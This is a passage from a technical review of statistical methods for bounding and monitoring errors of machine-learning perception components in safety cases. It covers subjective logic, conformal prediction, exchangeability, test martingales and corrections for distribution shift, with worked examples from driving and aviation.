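Herd and Burton applied this to a network that recognises construction-site signs. It found 470 of 480 signs, a recall of 98%. The resulting opinion has a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. They derived a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1% from the Beta distribution and recommended the lower end as the cautious estimate. This seems to be a 99% interval, since the distribution's 95% interval runs from about 96.2% to 98.9%.

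The paper further reduces the estimate to account for calibration errors, using trust discounting, which multiplies the belief and disbelief about recall by the belief that the model is well calibrated and assigns the remainder to uncertainty. The cautious estimate falls to 94%, although a Fraunhofer blog post about the paper gives about 95%. The paper states an uncertainty of 0.0002 for the calibration opinion, but its formula gives 2/482, or about 0.004. With the corrected value, the discounted opinion is as uncertain as one based on a test of about 155 signs.

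It is hard to see why calibration should have this effect, because the network found 470 of the 480 signs whatever probabilities it stated. Herd and Burton argue that bad calibration can lead to misclassifications, but the count of 10 missed signs already includes these. Gaps in the test data are a better reason for doubt. The lower limit falls to 91% when 1% of the specified combinations of conditions are missing, and to 70% when 10% are missing. But the chosen operation also determines the size of these reductions, because nobody has measured how the network performs in the missing conditions. Herd and Burton acknowledge that empirical work still has to check how well their distributions capture the actual statistical uncertainty, so the 94% is better understood as a structured judgement than as a bound with a known confidence level.

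Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate opinion for each situation, such as fog at dawn or dusk. These situations resemble the leaves of a wrapper's decision tree, but engineers define them in advance instead of learning them from data. On a set of driving images, a detector found 65.3% of 24,650 people overall but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall figure has very little uncertainty, so a reviewer who saw only that figure would not notice the problem. Herd and colleagues also weight the opinions by how often each situation occurs. This gives the same overall estimate with about 21 times as much uncertainty, because it accounts for the situations with few data.

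Herd and colleagues use a neutral prior, which pulls their recall estimates for rare situations towards 50%, so the estimates are not cautious bounds. For fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate is 25%, slightly above the observed 23%, while a one-sided 95% lower bound would be about 9%. The test data contained one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, but the estimated recall for that situation is 33%. Herd and colleagues regard this as an improvement on reporting 0% from a single case, and they show the large uncertainty beside it. But a safety case that quoted only the 33% would imply some success in a situation where the detector had none in the test.

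Mistakes about the situation can do more damage. Herd and colleagues simulated this by moving part of the clear-day evidence into other situations. If 10% of it ended up under fog at dawn or dusk, the formulas would raise the recall estimate there from 25% to about 63% and reduce the uncertainty from 0.083 to about 0.004. The estimate would be badly wrong but appear well supported. Herd and colleagues describe the effect more mildly, as losing some of the benefit of separate situations. This problem affects a wrapper less, because its leaves depend on what the sensors report. As long as a rain sensor makes the same errors in calibration and in operation, the count for "sensor reports rain" remains valid.

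### Updating confidence in operation

Subjective logic can also be used to update confidence in a claim while the system is running. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), Herd, Heinemann and colleagues apply it to a simulated car that has to detect construction cones. The initial claim rests on a test in which the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones. In operation, a monitor checks windows of ten frames and records a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. Windows without violations gradually increase belief in the claim.

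Each violation immediately incurs a penalty that moves belief to disbelief. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues describe this rule as deliberately non-Bayesian. They want a prompt reaction that can trigger human oversight or operating restrictions, and simply adding one bad frame to evidence from 2,440 cones would hardly change the result. The drawback is that the belief no longer corresponds to an estimated frequency of success.

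The threshold for a violation is also much looser than the original claim. A detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in a claim based on 95.7% recall would keep rising. The method assumes that successive windows are independent, which is unlikely on a single stretch of road. The monitor also needs the true positions of the cones, which are available in the simulator but not on a real road. Developers choose the thresholds and decide how much uncertainty to add for doubts about the test data.

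### Bayesian assurance measures

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) estimates the probability that a whole system behaves as required. Its example is an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimates from camera images how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a conventional controller steers. The assurance measure is the probability that the true distance from the centreline is less than 2 metres.

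Asaadi and colleagues calculate it with a dynamic Bayesian network, which models how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. In this model, the true distance depends on the previous distance, the neural network's previous estimates, the current image, and whether a detector considers that image unusual. They fitted these relationships to data from a flight simulator, using an ensemble of 280 decision trees to link each image to the likely position of the aircraft. Their earlier paper, *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2019), modeled the neural network's errors with a Gaussian process, but they found that this method required too much computation for the images used here.

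This measure is closer to harm than an error rate for the neural network alone. If the controller corrects for a brief error before the aircraft drifts too far, the error does not count as a failure. The model can also predict the probability a short time ahead, which could give the system time to stop the aircraft. But it requires assumptions about how the entire system behaves. Professional pilots helped set the 2-metre limit, and the analysts chose the variables, their connections and the prior distributions.

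The choice of intervals strongly affects the assurance measure when the observations are unlike the data used to build the model. Asaadi and colleagues divide the true distance into nine intervals, seven of which lie within the 2-metre limit. For such observations, the model assigns equal probability to all nine, which they consider an advantage because it expresses ignorance. But the assurance measure is then 7/9, or 78%. If the model instead treated every position across a 30-metre runway as equally likely, the measure would be 13%.

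Anyone using the measure in a safety case would need to check its calibration on recorded taxi runs, and check it separately for conditions missing from the simulator.

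## Exchangeability as an assumption that the safety case must justify

Conformal thresholds, wrapper bounds and the stop-sign calculation all use labelled cases to predict errors on future ones. In conformal prediction, the assumption that permits this is exchangeability. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the calibration cases, each an input with its true answer, and let Zₙ₊₁ be the new case. They are exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n + 1,

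(Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) and (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)) have the same joint distribution.

Exchangeability is a condition on the process that produces the data, so nobody can confirm it by inspecting a finished dataset. A safety case has to justify it with evidence about how the team collected the calibration data and how people will use the system.

### How engineered systems break the proof

The second step of the coverage proof relies on the new case's score being equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 scores. The other steps only involve counting, but this one requires exchangeable cases and a single score function that developers fixed without using the calibration cases. Engineered systems can violate either requirement.

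Consecutive video frames are not exchangeable, and they tend to get similar scores. The probability that a frame from a new drive scores higher than every calibration frame is therefore much greater than the bound in the proof.

Filtering has a similar effect. If annotators discard blurred images because they can't label them, the calibration images are easier than those on the road, and a new image's score tends to rank high among the calibration scores. The guarantee still holds if the system applies the same filter in operation, but then it covers only the images that pass.

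When data drift, a case's position in time helps predict its score. For example, if lenses get dirtier over the years, the latest case tends to have one of the highest scores. Shuffling the data before splitting them into calibration and test sets hides this problem. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) built prediction intervals for Australian electricity data with a target coverage of 90%. Actual coverage was 85.2% with the records in their original order and 89.9% after shuffling.

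A system's actions can also change its later inputs. Suppose human drivers recorded the calibration data, but the finished car slows down whenever a distance interval is wide. The car will then encounter pedestrians at different speeds and distances than the human drivers did. The new cases also depend on the calibration cases, because these set the threshold that determines the interval widths.

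Retraining the model after calibration violates the requirement that all scores come from the same function. The calibration scores come from the old model and the new score comes from the retrained one, so the new score's rank among them means little even if the images are exchangeable. Compressing the model to run on cheaper hardware causes the same problem. Developers can fix it by recomputing the calibration scores with the new model, as long as that model was not trained on the calibration cases.

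Tuning the score function on the calibration set makes it depend on the cases it ranks. Suppose a team with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target tries 20 unrelated score functions and keeps the one whose prediction sets look smallest. If that is also the one whose threshold covers the smallest share of the population, average coverage would fall from 90.1% to about 84%. Real candidates resemble one another, so the loss would usually be smaller, but the team could not calculate the loss from the calibration set alone.

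### Ten thousand frames from 50 drives

Suppose a team calibrates on 10,000 frames, 200 from each of 50 drives, and treats them as 10,000 exchangeable cases. To see how wrong this can be, take the extreme case where all frames from a drive have the same score. The 50 drives and one new drive are exchangeable, so the new drive's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51.

| Target coverage | Threshold among the 10,000 frame scores | Drive it comes from | Actual average coverage |
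|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,001st | 46th of 50 | 90.2% |
| 95% | 9,501st | 48th of 50 | 94.1% |
| 99% | 9,901st | 50th of 50 | 98.0% |
| 99.9% | 9,991st | 50th of 50 | 98.0% |

At a 99.9% target, the miss rate is almost 20 times the permitted 0.1%. At a 90% target, average coverage is fine, but the threshold is much less reliable than it looks. For 10,000 independent cases, the Beta distribution would support a claim of 89.5% coverage at 95% confidence, but with 50 drives it supports only 82.6%.

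Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, give a method for such data. They assume hierarchical exchangeability, which means that the groups are exchangeable with one another and so are the observations within each group. With K calibration groups, each observation in group j, which has N_j observations, gets a weight of

1/((K + 1)N_j),

and the remaining weight of 1/(K + 1) goes to a score of infinity, which stands in for the new group. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

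Here each frame has a weight of 1/10,200. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 9,180th smallest score instead of the 9,001st. All 10,000 frames together have a weight of 50/51, or about 98.04%. If α is below 1/51, this total is less than 1 − α, so the threshold is infinite and every prediction set must contain all possible answers. More frames from the same drives would not change this. A finite threshold for 99.9% coverage requires at least 999 drives.

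A simpler option is to pick one frame at random from each drive and use ordinary split conformal prediction with n = 50. Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas (2018) develop this kind of subsampling in *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* and recommend repeating it several times when users want a coverage guarantee.

Frames in a video are not exchangeable in their original order, but a team can shuffle them within each drive. The coverage guarantee then applies to a frame chosen at random from a new drive. It doesn't determine how the misses are spread over drives, so with 95% coverage, every interval could still miss in one drive out of 20.

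The method of Lee and colleagues gives every drive equal weight, regardless of length. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to new groups that already have a few labelled observations. This extension assumes that a group's size is unrelated to its data distribution. That is doubtful for drives, because a car in fog moves slowly and records more frames.

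Developers also have to decide whether the drive is the right unit. If three cars recorded all 50 drives, a badly aligned camera on one car would affect about a third of them, and n might be closer to three for a claim about new cars. Garcia-Ceja, Garcia-Banuelos and Jourdan (2023) found in *Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings* that randomly splitting wearable-sensor data, so that the same people appear in training and testing, overestimates performance for a new person. A coverage check on randomly split frames would be misleading in the same way, because the test frames would come from the same drives as the frames used to set the threshold.

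### How much coverage a departure can cost

Barber and colleagues bound the loss of coverage when exchangeability fails. They use the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. Let Z be the whole sequence of n + 1 cases, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. Developers can give each calibration case a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. Coverage is then at least

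1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · d(Z, Zⁱ), with w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ),

where d is the total-variation distance. Ordinary conformal prediction sets every wᵢ to 1. Under exchangeability, swapping two cases changes nothing, so all the distances are zero and the usual guarantee returns. If the cases are independent, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

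For example, suppose 5% of 1,000 independent calibration images show night scenes, compared with 30% of the images in use, and that day scenes and night scenes are otherwise unchanged. The distance dᵢ is 0.25 for every case, so the bound on the lost coverage is

(1,000/1,001) × (0.5 − 0.0625) ≈ 0.437.

With a 90% target, the theorem would guarantee only about 46% coverage. A direct argument guarantees at least 65% in this simple case, because the share of cases that any given threshold covers can differ by at most 0.25 between the two populations. The theorem's bound is weaker because it also holds when cases are dependent or their distributions differ from case to case.

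Giving older cases less weight limits the coverage lost to gradual drift. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 with each case, calibrating on 1,000 equally weighted cases could lose 10 percentage points of coverage. Reducing the weight by 1% for each step into the past lowers the possible loss to 2 points. But it also raises the new case's share of the total weight to about 1%, so no finite threshold exists for α below 0.01.

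The loss adds the same number of percentage points to the miss rate however small α is. Barber and colleagues note that this increase can be substantial when the target miss rate is very low. Even with the direct argument, a distance of 0.005 raises the permitted miss rate from 0.1% to 0.6%.

The distances are rarely known, because they compare the calibration data with labelled cases from future operation, which the team does not have. Even with samples from operation, a naive estimate of the distance would be close to 1 for camera images from the same road, because two finite collections will almost never share an image. Barber and colleagues prove a tighter version of the bound that compares only the prediction errors, which can be much more similar than the images. But a team with enough labelled cases from operation to estimate this distance could measure coverage on them directly.

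Barber and colleagues say that the bound is useful only with some prior knowledge of how the data may depart from exchangeability. In a safety case, the bound is probably best used to set a margin. A team that calibrates for 95% coverage but claims only 90% can tolerate a distance of 0.05 under the direct argument. The team then has to explain why the real distance should be smaller.

A clear violation of exchangeability can also reduce coverage only slightly. In an example from Barber and colleagues, the probability that the true answer is 1 alternates between 0.5 + ε and 0.5 − ε from one case to the next. A long enough record would make the pattern obvious, but for ε = 0.005 the loss of coverage is at most 2 percentage points.

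### Testing by betting against exchangeability

Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, reviews a way to test exchangeability while cases arrive one after another. Each new case gets a p-value, which is roughly the share of the scores so far that are at least as high as its own:

pₙ = (number of scores above sₙ + θₙ × number equal to sₙ)/n,

where sₙ is the new score, which counts among those equal to itself, and θₙ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the cases are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

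The test is a series of bets against this even spread. A bettor starts with a capital of 1. Before each case, the bettor chooses a non-negative betting function f with an area of 1 under its curve between 0 and 1, and may use earlier p-values to choose it. When the new p-value pₙ arrives, the capital is multiplied by f(pₙ). For an evenly spread p-value, the average of f(pₙ) is exactly 1, so the bet is fair and the capital does not tend to grow. A process with this property is called a martingale, and this one is a conformal test martingale.

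The betting function f(p) = 1/(2√p) increases the capital when p-values are small, meaning that scores are unusually high. For p-values of 0.04, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.09, the factors are 2.5, 5, 1 and 1.67, which raise the capital from 1 to about 20.8. If the cases are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C by Ville's inequality, which Angelopoulos and colleagues use for this purpose. An alarm at 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, however long the monitoring continues. An ordinary test at the 5% level, repeated every week, would eventually raise a false alarm.

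Even standard benchmark data can fail a test of exchangeability. Vovk applied a conventional test to the nonconformity scores of the US Postal Service dataset of handwritten digits and obtained a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹. A conformal martingale on the same digits also reached a huge value, which is evidence against exchangeability.

### Why a quiet test is weak evidence

Small departures from exchangeability take many cases to detect. Suppose the miss rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%. A bettor who knew exactly what had changed, and bet only on whether each interval missed, would typically need about 7,700 labelled cases to reach a capital of 20. With 50 drives, such a test would almost certainly not detect the change.

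Late changes can take even longer to detect. With the betting function above, capital typically shrinks by about 18% per case while the data are exchangeable. After 1,000 such cases it is around 10⁻⁸⁴, and the bettor must recover this loss before the alarm can sound. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the delay of the standard method can grow in proportion to the time before the change. The paper's method starts a new bet at every case and combines the bets with weights that preserve the limit on false alarms, so the delay grows only with the logarithm of that time. In one of the paper's simulations, this method detected the change up to about 350 times faster.

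A conformal martingale cannot detect a change in the data that leaves its p-values uniformly distributed. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, simulated an input and an answer with a correlation of one half, both with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When both means moved to 2, the martingale's capital rose above 10²⁵⁵. When they moved to 20 and 10, the capital fell, as it would have without a shift. The second shift left the relationship between input and answer unchanged, and the p-values came from a score that depended only on that relationship.

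Hallberg Szabadváry points out that the prediction intervals remained valid and equally narrow after the undetected change, so these martingales detect only changes that disturb the p-values and therefore the coverage guarantee. This is reassuring for a claim about average coverage, but it doesn't support other claims in the safety case, such as the claim that the inputs are still within the application scope. Coverage could also fall at night and rise by day without changing the overall distribution of p-values.

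The test can also raise an alarm when nothing harmful has changed. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, studied models that forecast the next 96 values of a time series at every step, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 true values. In simulations without any harmful change, the capital reached the 5% alarm level in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when forecasts shared no true values, and in 58 or 59 of 60 when the values overlapped. Consecutive video frames would probably cause similar alarms. A team that wants to detect changes between drives should therefore give the test one randomly chosen frame per drive.

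Han and colleagues also found that when a model keeps learning in operation, its monitor can miss a lasting change because the model adapts before the evidence builds up. The original, frozen model's errors stayed high and gave a clearer signal. Monitoring a frozen copy therefore seems sensible, but its errors are known only for labelled cases.

Vovk suggests retraining the model when the data stop being exchangeable. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats how to respond as a separate decision, which seems wiser for a safety-related system. In experiments by Han and colleagues, automatic responses to alarms sometimes made forecasts worse.

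### An entry in the list of assurance deficits

A context statement such as "Calibration data and operational data are exchangeable" is not enough to justify the assumption in a safety case. A reviewer could not tell from it whether the unit is a frame or a drive, what evidence anyone has collected, or how much coverage would remain if the statement were false. The statement would also read the same after the team retrained the model.

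The team has to answer these questions when it records the assumption as an assurance deficit. The invented entry below concerns the emergency brake, whose perception component gives an interval for the distance to the nearest pedestrian. The team calibrated these intervals for 95% coverage on 10,000 frames from 50 drives.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim affected | In the application scope, which includes snow, the interval contains the true distance in at least 90% of frames. The confidence level is 95%. |
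| Assumption | The 50 calibration drives and all future drives are independent draws from one distribution, and are therefore exchangeable. Frames within a drive are not independent. |
| Evidence for it | The team picked the drives at random from all the fleet's trips between April and September, and did not train or tune on them. A test martingale on one random frame per drive, in date order, never exceeded 2. This is weak evidence because it rests on 50 cases. |
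| Counter-evidence | No recording contains snow. Trip logs show snow on 10% of the fleet's drives over a year. |
| Estimated effect on the bound | Treating all frames as independent gave a lower bound of 94.6% on coverage. One random frame per drive gives 90.9%. If every interval missed in snow, the bound would be 0.9 × 90.9% = 81.8%, which is below the claim. |
| Action taken | The team reset the threshold to the 49th smallest of 50 scores, one per drive. It removed snow from the application scope, and the car relies on radar when it detects snow. The team will record at least 50 drives in snow and calibrate a separate threshold on them. |
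| Reopen if | Anyone retrains or compresses the model, changes the camera, or uses the calibration drives for tuning; the fleet enters a new region; or a martingale on newly labelled drives reaches 20. |

With only the context statement, the safety case would have kept the figure of 94.6%, above the required 90%. The entry shows that the claim holds only without snow, where the margin is less than one percentage point.

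The fall from 94.6% to 90.9% follows mathematically once the team accepts the drive as the unit. The 81.8% figure is less secure because it is a worst case only for the one gap the team noticed, and it assumes that winter drives without snow are like summer ones. Low sun and early darkness make that assumption doubtful, so a reviewer should ask for winter recordings before accepting the 90.9% figure for year-round use.

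## Loss of calibration and coverage under distribution shift, and the corrections

Fog, a new camera or a change of season can alter a model's scores. Researchers have measured how much such changes degrade calibration and coverage, mostly by fitting a method to one dataset and testing it on another that differs in a known way. The losses range from small under mild changes to very large under severe ones.

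### Calibration on corrupted images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made an early large comparison. They trained image classifiers on clean photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 80 distorted versions of the test images (16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities). The table shows quartiles of the expected calibration error (ECE) over the distorted versions.

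| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

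Ensembles lost the least calibration under heavy distortion, and five networks were enough for most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters was no better calibrated than the ordinary one, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone.

The ranking of methods on easy data did not hold on harder data. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling and dropout were better calibrated than the ensemble, but at the upper quartile the ensemble was clearly better calibrated. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that better calibration on unshifted test data does not usually carry over to shifted data. On ad-click data in which they replaced some features at random, temperature scaling was worse than no correction (median ECE 0.113 versus 0.097).

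Those results came from artificial corruptions and 2019 networks. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) tests newer image models and finds a similar pattern. Correcting the probabilities after training helped at the two lowest levels of corruption, then helped less as corruption increased. Under severe shift, it could leave a model worse calibrated than no correction. The newer models still had a lower ECE after correction than the older ones, even under severe shift. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network trained on digits from postal codes and house numbers had an ECE roughly ten times as high on the MNIST digits.

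### Coverage at three levels of shift

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) compared 12 methods that give 95% prediction intervals, using seven engineering datasets on subjects such as concrete strength, ship hull resistance and the remaining life of turbofan engines. For most of the datasets, they chose a physical variable that might differ between training and use, such as the age of the concrete.

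Without shift, the training and test data came from a random split. Under mild shift, both sets covered the whole range of the variable, but the test data lay mostly at one end. Under severe shift, the test data in five datasets lay entirely beyond the training range, such as concrete older than any in training. In the other two, the test data came from a new engine fault and from an air-quality sensor's first winter. The table shows average coverage for seven of the methods and average interval width as a share of the full range of true values.

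| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Mild shift, worst subgroup | Severe shift | Width under severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Quantile forest | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Boosted trees (NGBoost) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
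| Split conformal | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Split conformal prediction achieved its guaranteed coverage without shift, but under shift its coverage fell below that of several methods that have no guarantee. The conformal Gaussian process lost the least coverage, but its intervals under severe shift averaged two thirds of the full range. Its coverage also varied from 0.32 on the ship hull dataset to 1.00 on the concrete dataset, so the average of 0.75 across the seven datasets would poorly predict its coverage on another.

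Lawal and colleagues also scored the methods on coverage and width together, and found no consistent ranking under severe shift. They found none without shift either, but a test on only seven datasets could easily miss a real difference. Their result for tuning is clearer. Settings that performed better on held-out data from the old conditions also tended to perform better without shift and under mild shift, but the correlation between held-out performance and performance under severe shift was 0.04.

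The kind of shift affected coverage more than the method did. Coverage under severe shift averaged 0.46 on the five datasets that required extrapolation and 0.81 on the other two. Methods built on decision trees extrapolate poorly because a tree gives the same prediction for every value beyond its last split. In the data on heating buildings, the training set stopped at 25% glazing. At 40% glazing, two of these methods still predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m², while the true average was 25.4. All the tree-based methods that always gave an interval had coverage of 0.02 to 0.04 there. Conformal calibration could not correct this because it widened the intervals by an amount that was right for buildings with at most 25% glazing.

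The ensemble's intervals were too narrow under severe shift, but they still tended to be wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65. Interval width could therefore have remained a useful warning of large errors even after coverage fell below the stated 95%.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) found an even larger drop in five models of chronic kidney disease calibrated for 90% coverage. Coverage was between 80% and 98% on test patients from the same source, but between 21% and 25% on a demonstration version of a second hospital dataset. Naming one of the two diagnoses at random would have covered about half the patients. Logistic regression had the lowest coverage on the first group of patients and the second highest on the other. A demonstration dataset is weak evidence about hospitals in general,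 but the paper shows that good coverage on one population can be a poor guide to coverage on another.

### Why old settings fail on new data

A conformal threshold stays fixed when conditions change. Suppose a distance estimator's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 metre, so that 95% of them are within ±1.96 metres. If fog doubles the standard deviation, an interval of ±1.96 metres contains the true distance only 67% of the time. The intervals are the same width as before, so only labelled cases from the fog would reveal the loss of coverage.

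Coverage on new data is the share of new nonconformity scores at or below the old threshold. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), a case study of the COVID-19 pandemic, compared the old and new scores. On its worst tasks, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions was 0.68 to 0.96. The loss of coverage equals the gap at the threshold, so it could not have exceeded these figures at any threshold.

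Temperature scaling has the same weakness. Suppose a two-class classifier states 80% confidence on held-out data and is right 88% of the time. A temperature of 0.70 raises its stated confidence to 88%. If blur then lowers its accuracy to 70% without changing its raw outputs, the corrected confidence is 18 percentage points too high, while the uncorrected confidence would have been 10 points too high. This is one way a correction can do harm under severe shift, as *Beyond Overconfidence* observed.

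To correct for a shift without labels from the new conditions, a team has to assume that something stayed the same. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relationship between input and label does not. Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) adapts the conformal threshold to a new mix of inputs. The split version works as follows:

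1. For each calibration input xᵢ, calculate the density ratio w(xᵢ), which is how much more common such an input is in use than in the calibration data.
2. For a new input x, give the i-th calibration score a weight of w(xᵢ)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)). Give the remaining weight, w(x)/(w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)), to a score of infinity.
3. Take as the threshold the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α.

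Coverage is then at least 1 − α, averaged over the inputs seen in use, provided that the ratio is exact, the relationship between input and answer is unchanged, and every kind of input seen in use could also have appeared in the calibration data (overlapping support).

Suppose 5% of 1,000 calibration images show night scenes, compared with 30% of the images in use. An unweighted threshold that covers 92% of day scenes and 52% of night scenes has 90% coverage on the calibration mix but only 80% in use. The density ratio is 0.30/0.05 = 6 for night scenes and 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 for day scenes. Weighting the calibration scores by these ratios raises the threshold and brings coverage in use back to 90%, though coverage on night scenes alone may still be much lower.

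The weights also make the calibration set less informative. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that actual coverage becomes more variable and gives a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

(Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

In the example, the effective sample size is about 430, less than half of the 1,000 images. Each new night scene also puts a weight of 6/1,006, or about 0.6%, on the infinite score, so every night scene would get an infinite interval at a target of 99.5% coverage.

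Nobody knows the exact ratio for camera images. Teams usually estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires unlabelled inputs from operation. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives a probability c that an input is new, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). The exact guarantee no longer holds when the ratio is estimated.

In a simulation with five input variables, *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) found that a standard estimator of the density ratio was quite inaccurate, yet its errors barely affected the distribution of the scores. The estimator was still unusable because its largest weight was 36, so a guarantee for the calibration set actually used would have needed a safety margin of 20 percentage points, twice the permitted miss rate of 10%. *Weight Clipping for Robust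 Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) likewise finds that estimates vary greatly from sample to sample when the ratio has no upper limit.

Very large ratios also make the coverage error fall more slowly as the sample grows. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that this error can shrink in proportion to m^−(1 − 1/p), where m is the sample size and p, between 1 and 2, describes how rare the extreme ratios are. With p = 1.5, halving the error takes eight times as much data, instead of the usual four.

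In Lawal and colleagues' benchmark, a weighted method did well under mild shift, with average coverage of 0.95 and worst-subgroup coverage of 0.91, compared with 0.91 and 0.83 without weights. But on the ship hulls, where the effective sample size was 7, it gave infinite intervals for 76% of the test cases. Better estimates of the ratio would not have solved this. On the six datasets where the researchers knew the exact ratio, using it slightly increased the share of infinite intervals, from 26% to 28%.

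On the five datasets that required extrapolation, 98% of intervals were infinite, which is the right response because the calibration data contained nothing comparable. On the old concrete, however, the method gave finite intervals for 3% of cases, and these had coverage of 0.67. Overall coverage there was 99% if infinite intervals count as correct, so a safety case should report the coverage of finite intervals separately.

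The method also cannot account for a changed relationship between input and answer, because no weighting of inputs can correct such a change. On the engine and air-quality data, where the inputs overlapped but the relationship had changed, the finite intervals still had coverage of 0.97 and 0.95, though the theory does not guarantee this. A failed correction does not prove that the relationship changed, since the ratio may be wrong. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) therefore tests the assumptions as separate hypotheses, which seems a good model for a safety case.

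### Label-shift reweighting

Angelopoulos and colleagues treat label shift with the same strategy, except that the weights depend on the label instead of the input. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, developed this approach for classifiers. In their motivating medical example, a disease causes certain symptoms, and a pandemic changes how many patients have the disease but perhaps not what their symptoms look like.

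The ratio for class y is w(y) = q(y)/p(y), the class's share of cases in deployment divided by its share in the calibration data. The class of a new input is unknown, so the method calculates a separate threshold for each candidate class, using w(y) in place of w(x). Coverage is at least 1 − α when the ratios are known. When they are estimated, Podkopaev and Ramdas prove this bound only in the limit of infinite data for estimating them.

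The ratios can be estimated without new labels, from how often the classifier gives each answer. Suppose a detector reports "pedestrian" for 90% of pedestrians and 5% of other objects, and in new traffic it does so for 22% of all objects. If the share of pedestrians is π, then

0.90π + 0.05(1 − π) = 0.22,

so π is 0.20. If pedestrians made up 10% of the calibration data, their ratio is 2.

The calculation goes wrong if pedestrians become harder to recognise. Suppose they wear winter clothing and the detector reports only 60% of them. If pedestrians still make up 20% of objects, the detector would report "pedestrian" for 16% of objects, and the equation would give a share of about 13%. The correction would then give pedestrians too little weight while the detector was missing more of them.

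In a simulation with three classes whose shares changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, ordinary conformal sets fell short of their target coverage. Reweighting with either exact or estimated ratios restored it. On wine-quality data, estimated ratios did slightly worse than exact ones.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also consider calibrating each class separately, which is probably the better choice for a safety case with enough data. If every class has coverage of at least 90%, so does any mixture of them, and nobody has to estimate the new class proportions. The distribution of inputs within each class still has to stay the same.

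### Robust conformal prediction

A team may not know which aspect of the data will change. *Robust Validation* (2020) introduced robust conformal prediction, which raises the threshold enough to keep the target coverage under any change up to a chosen size. The size of a change is measured by a divergence between the old distribution P and the new one Q. One option is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (q/p − 1)² over the old data, where q/p is the ratio of the new joint density of inputs and answers to the old one.

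If a threshold has coverage β on the old data and the divergence is at most ρ, coverage on the new data is at least

β − √(ρβ(1 − β)).

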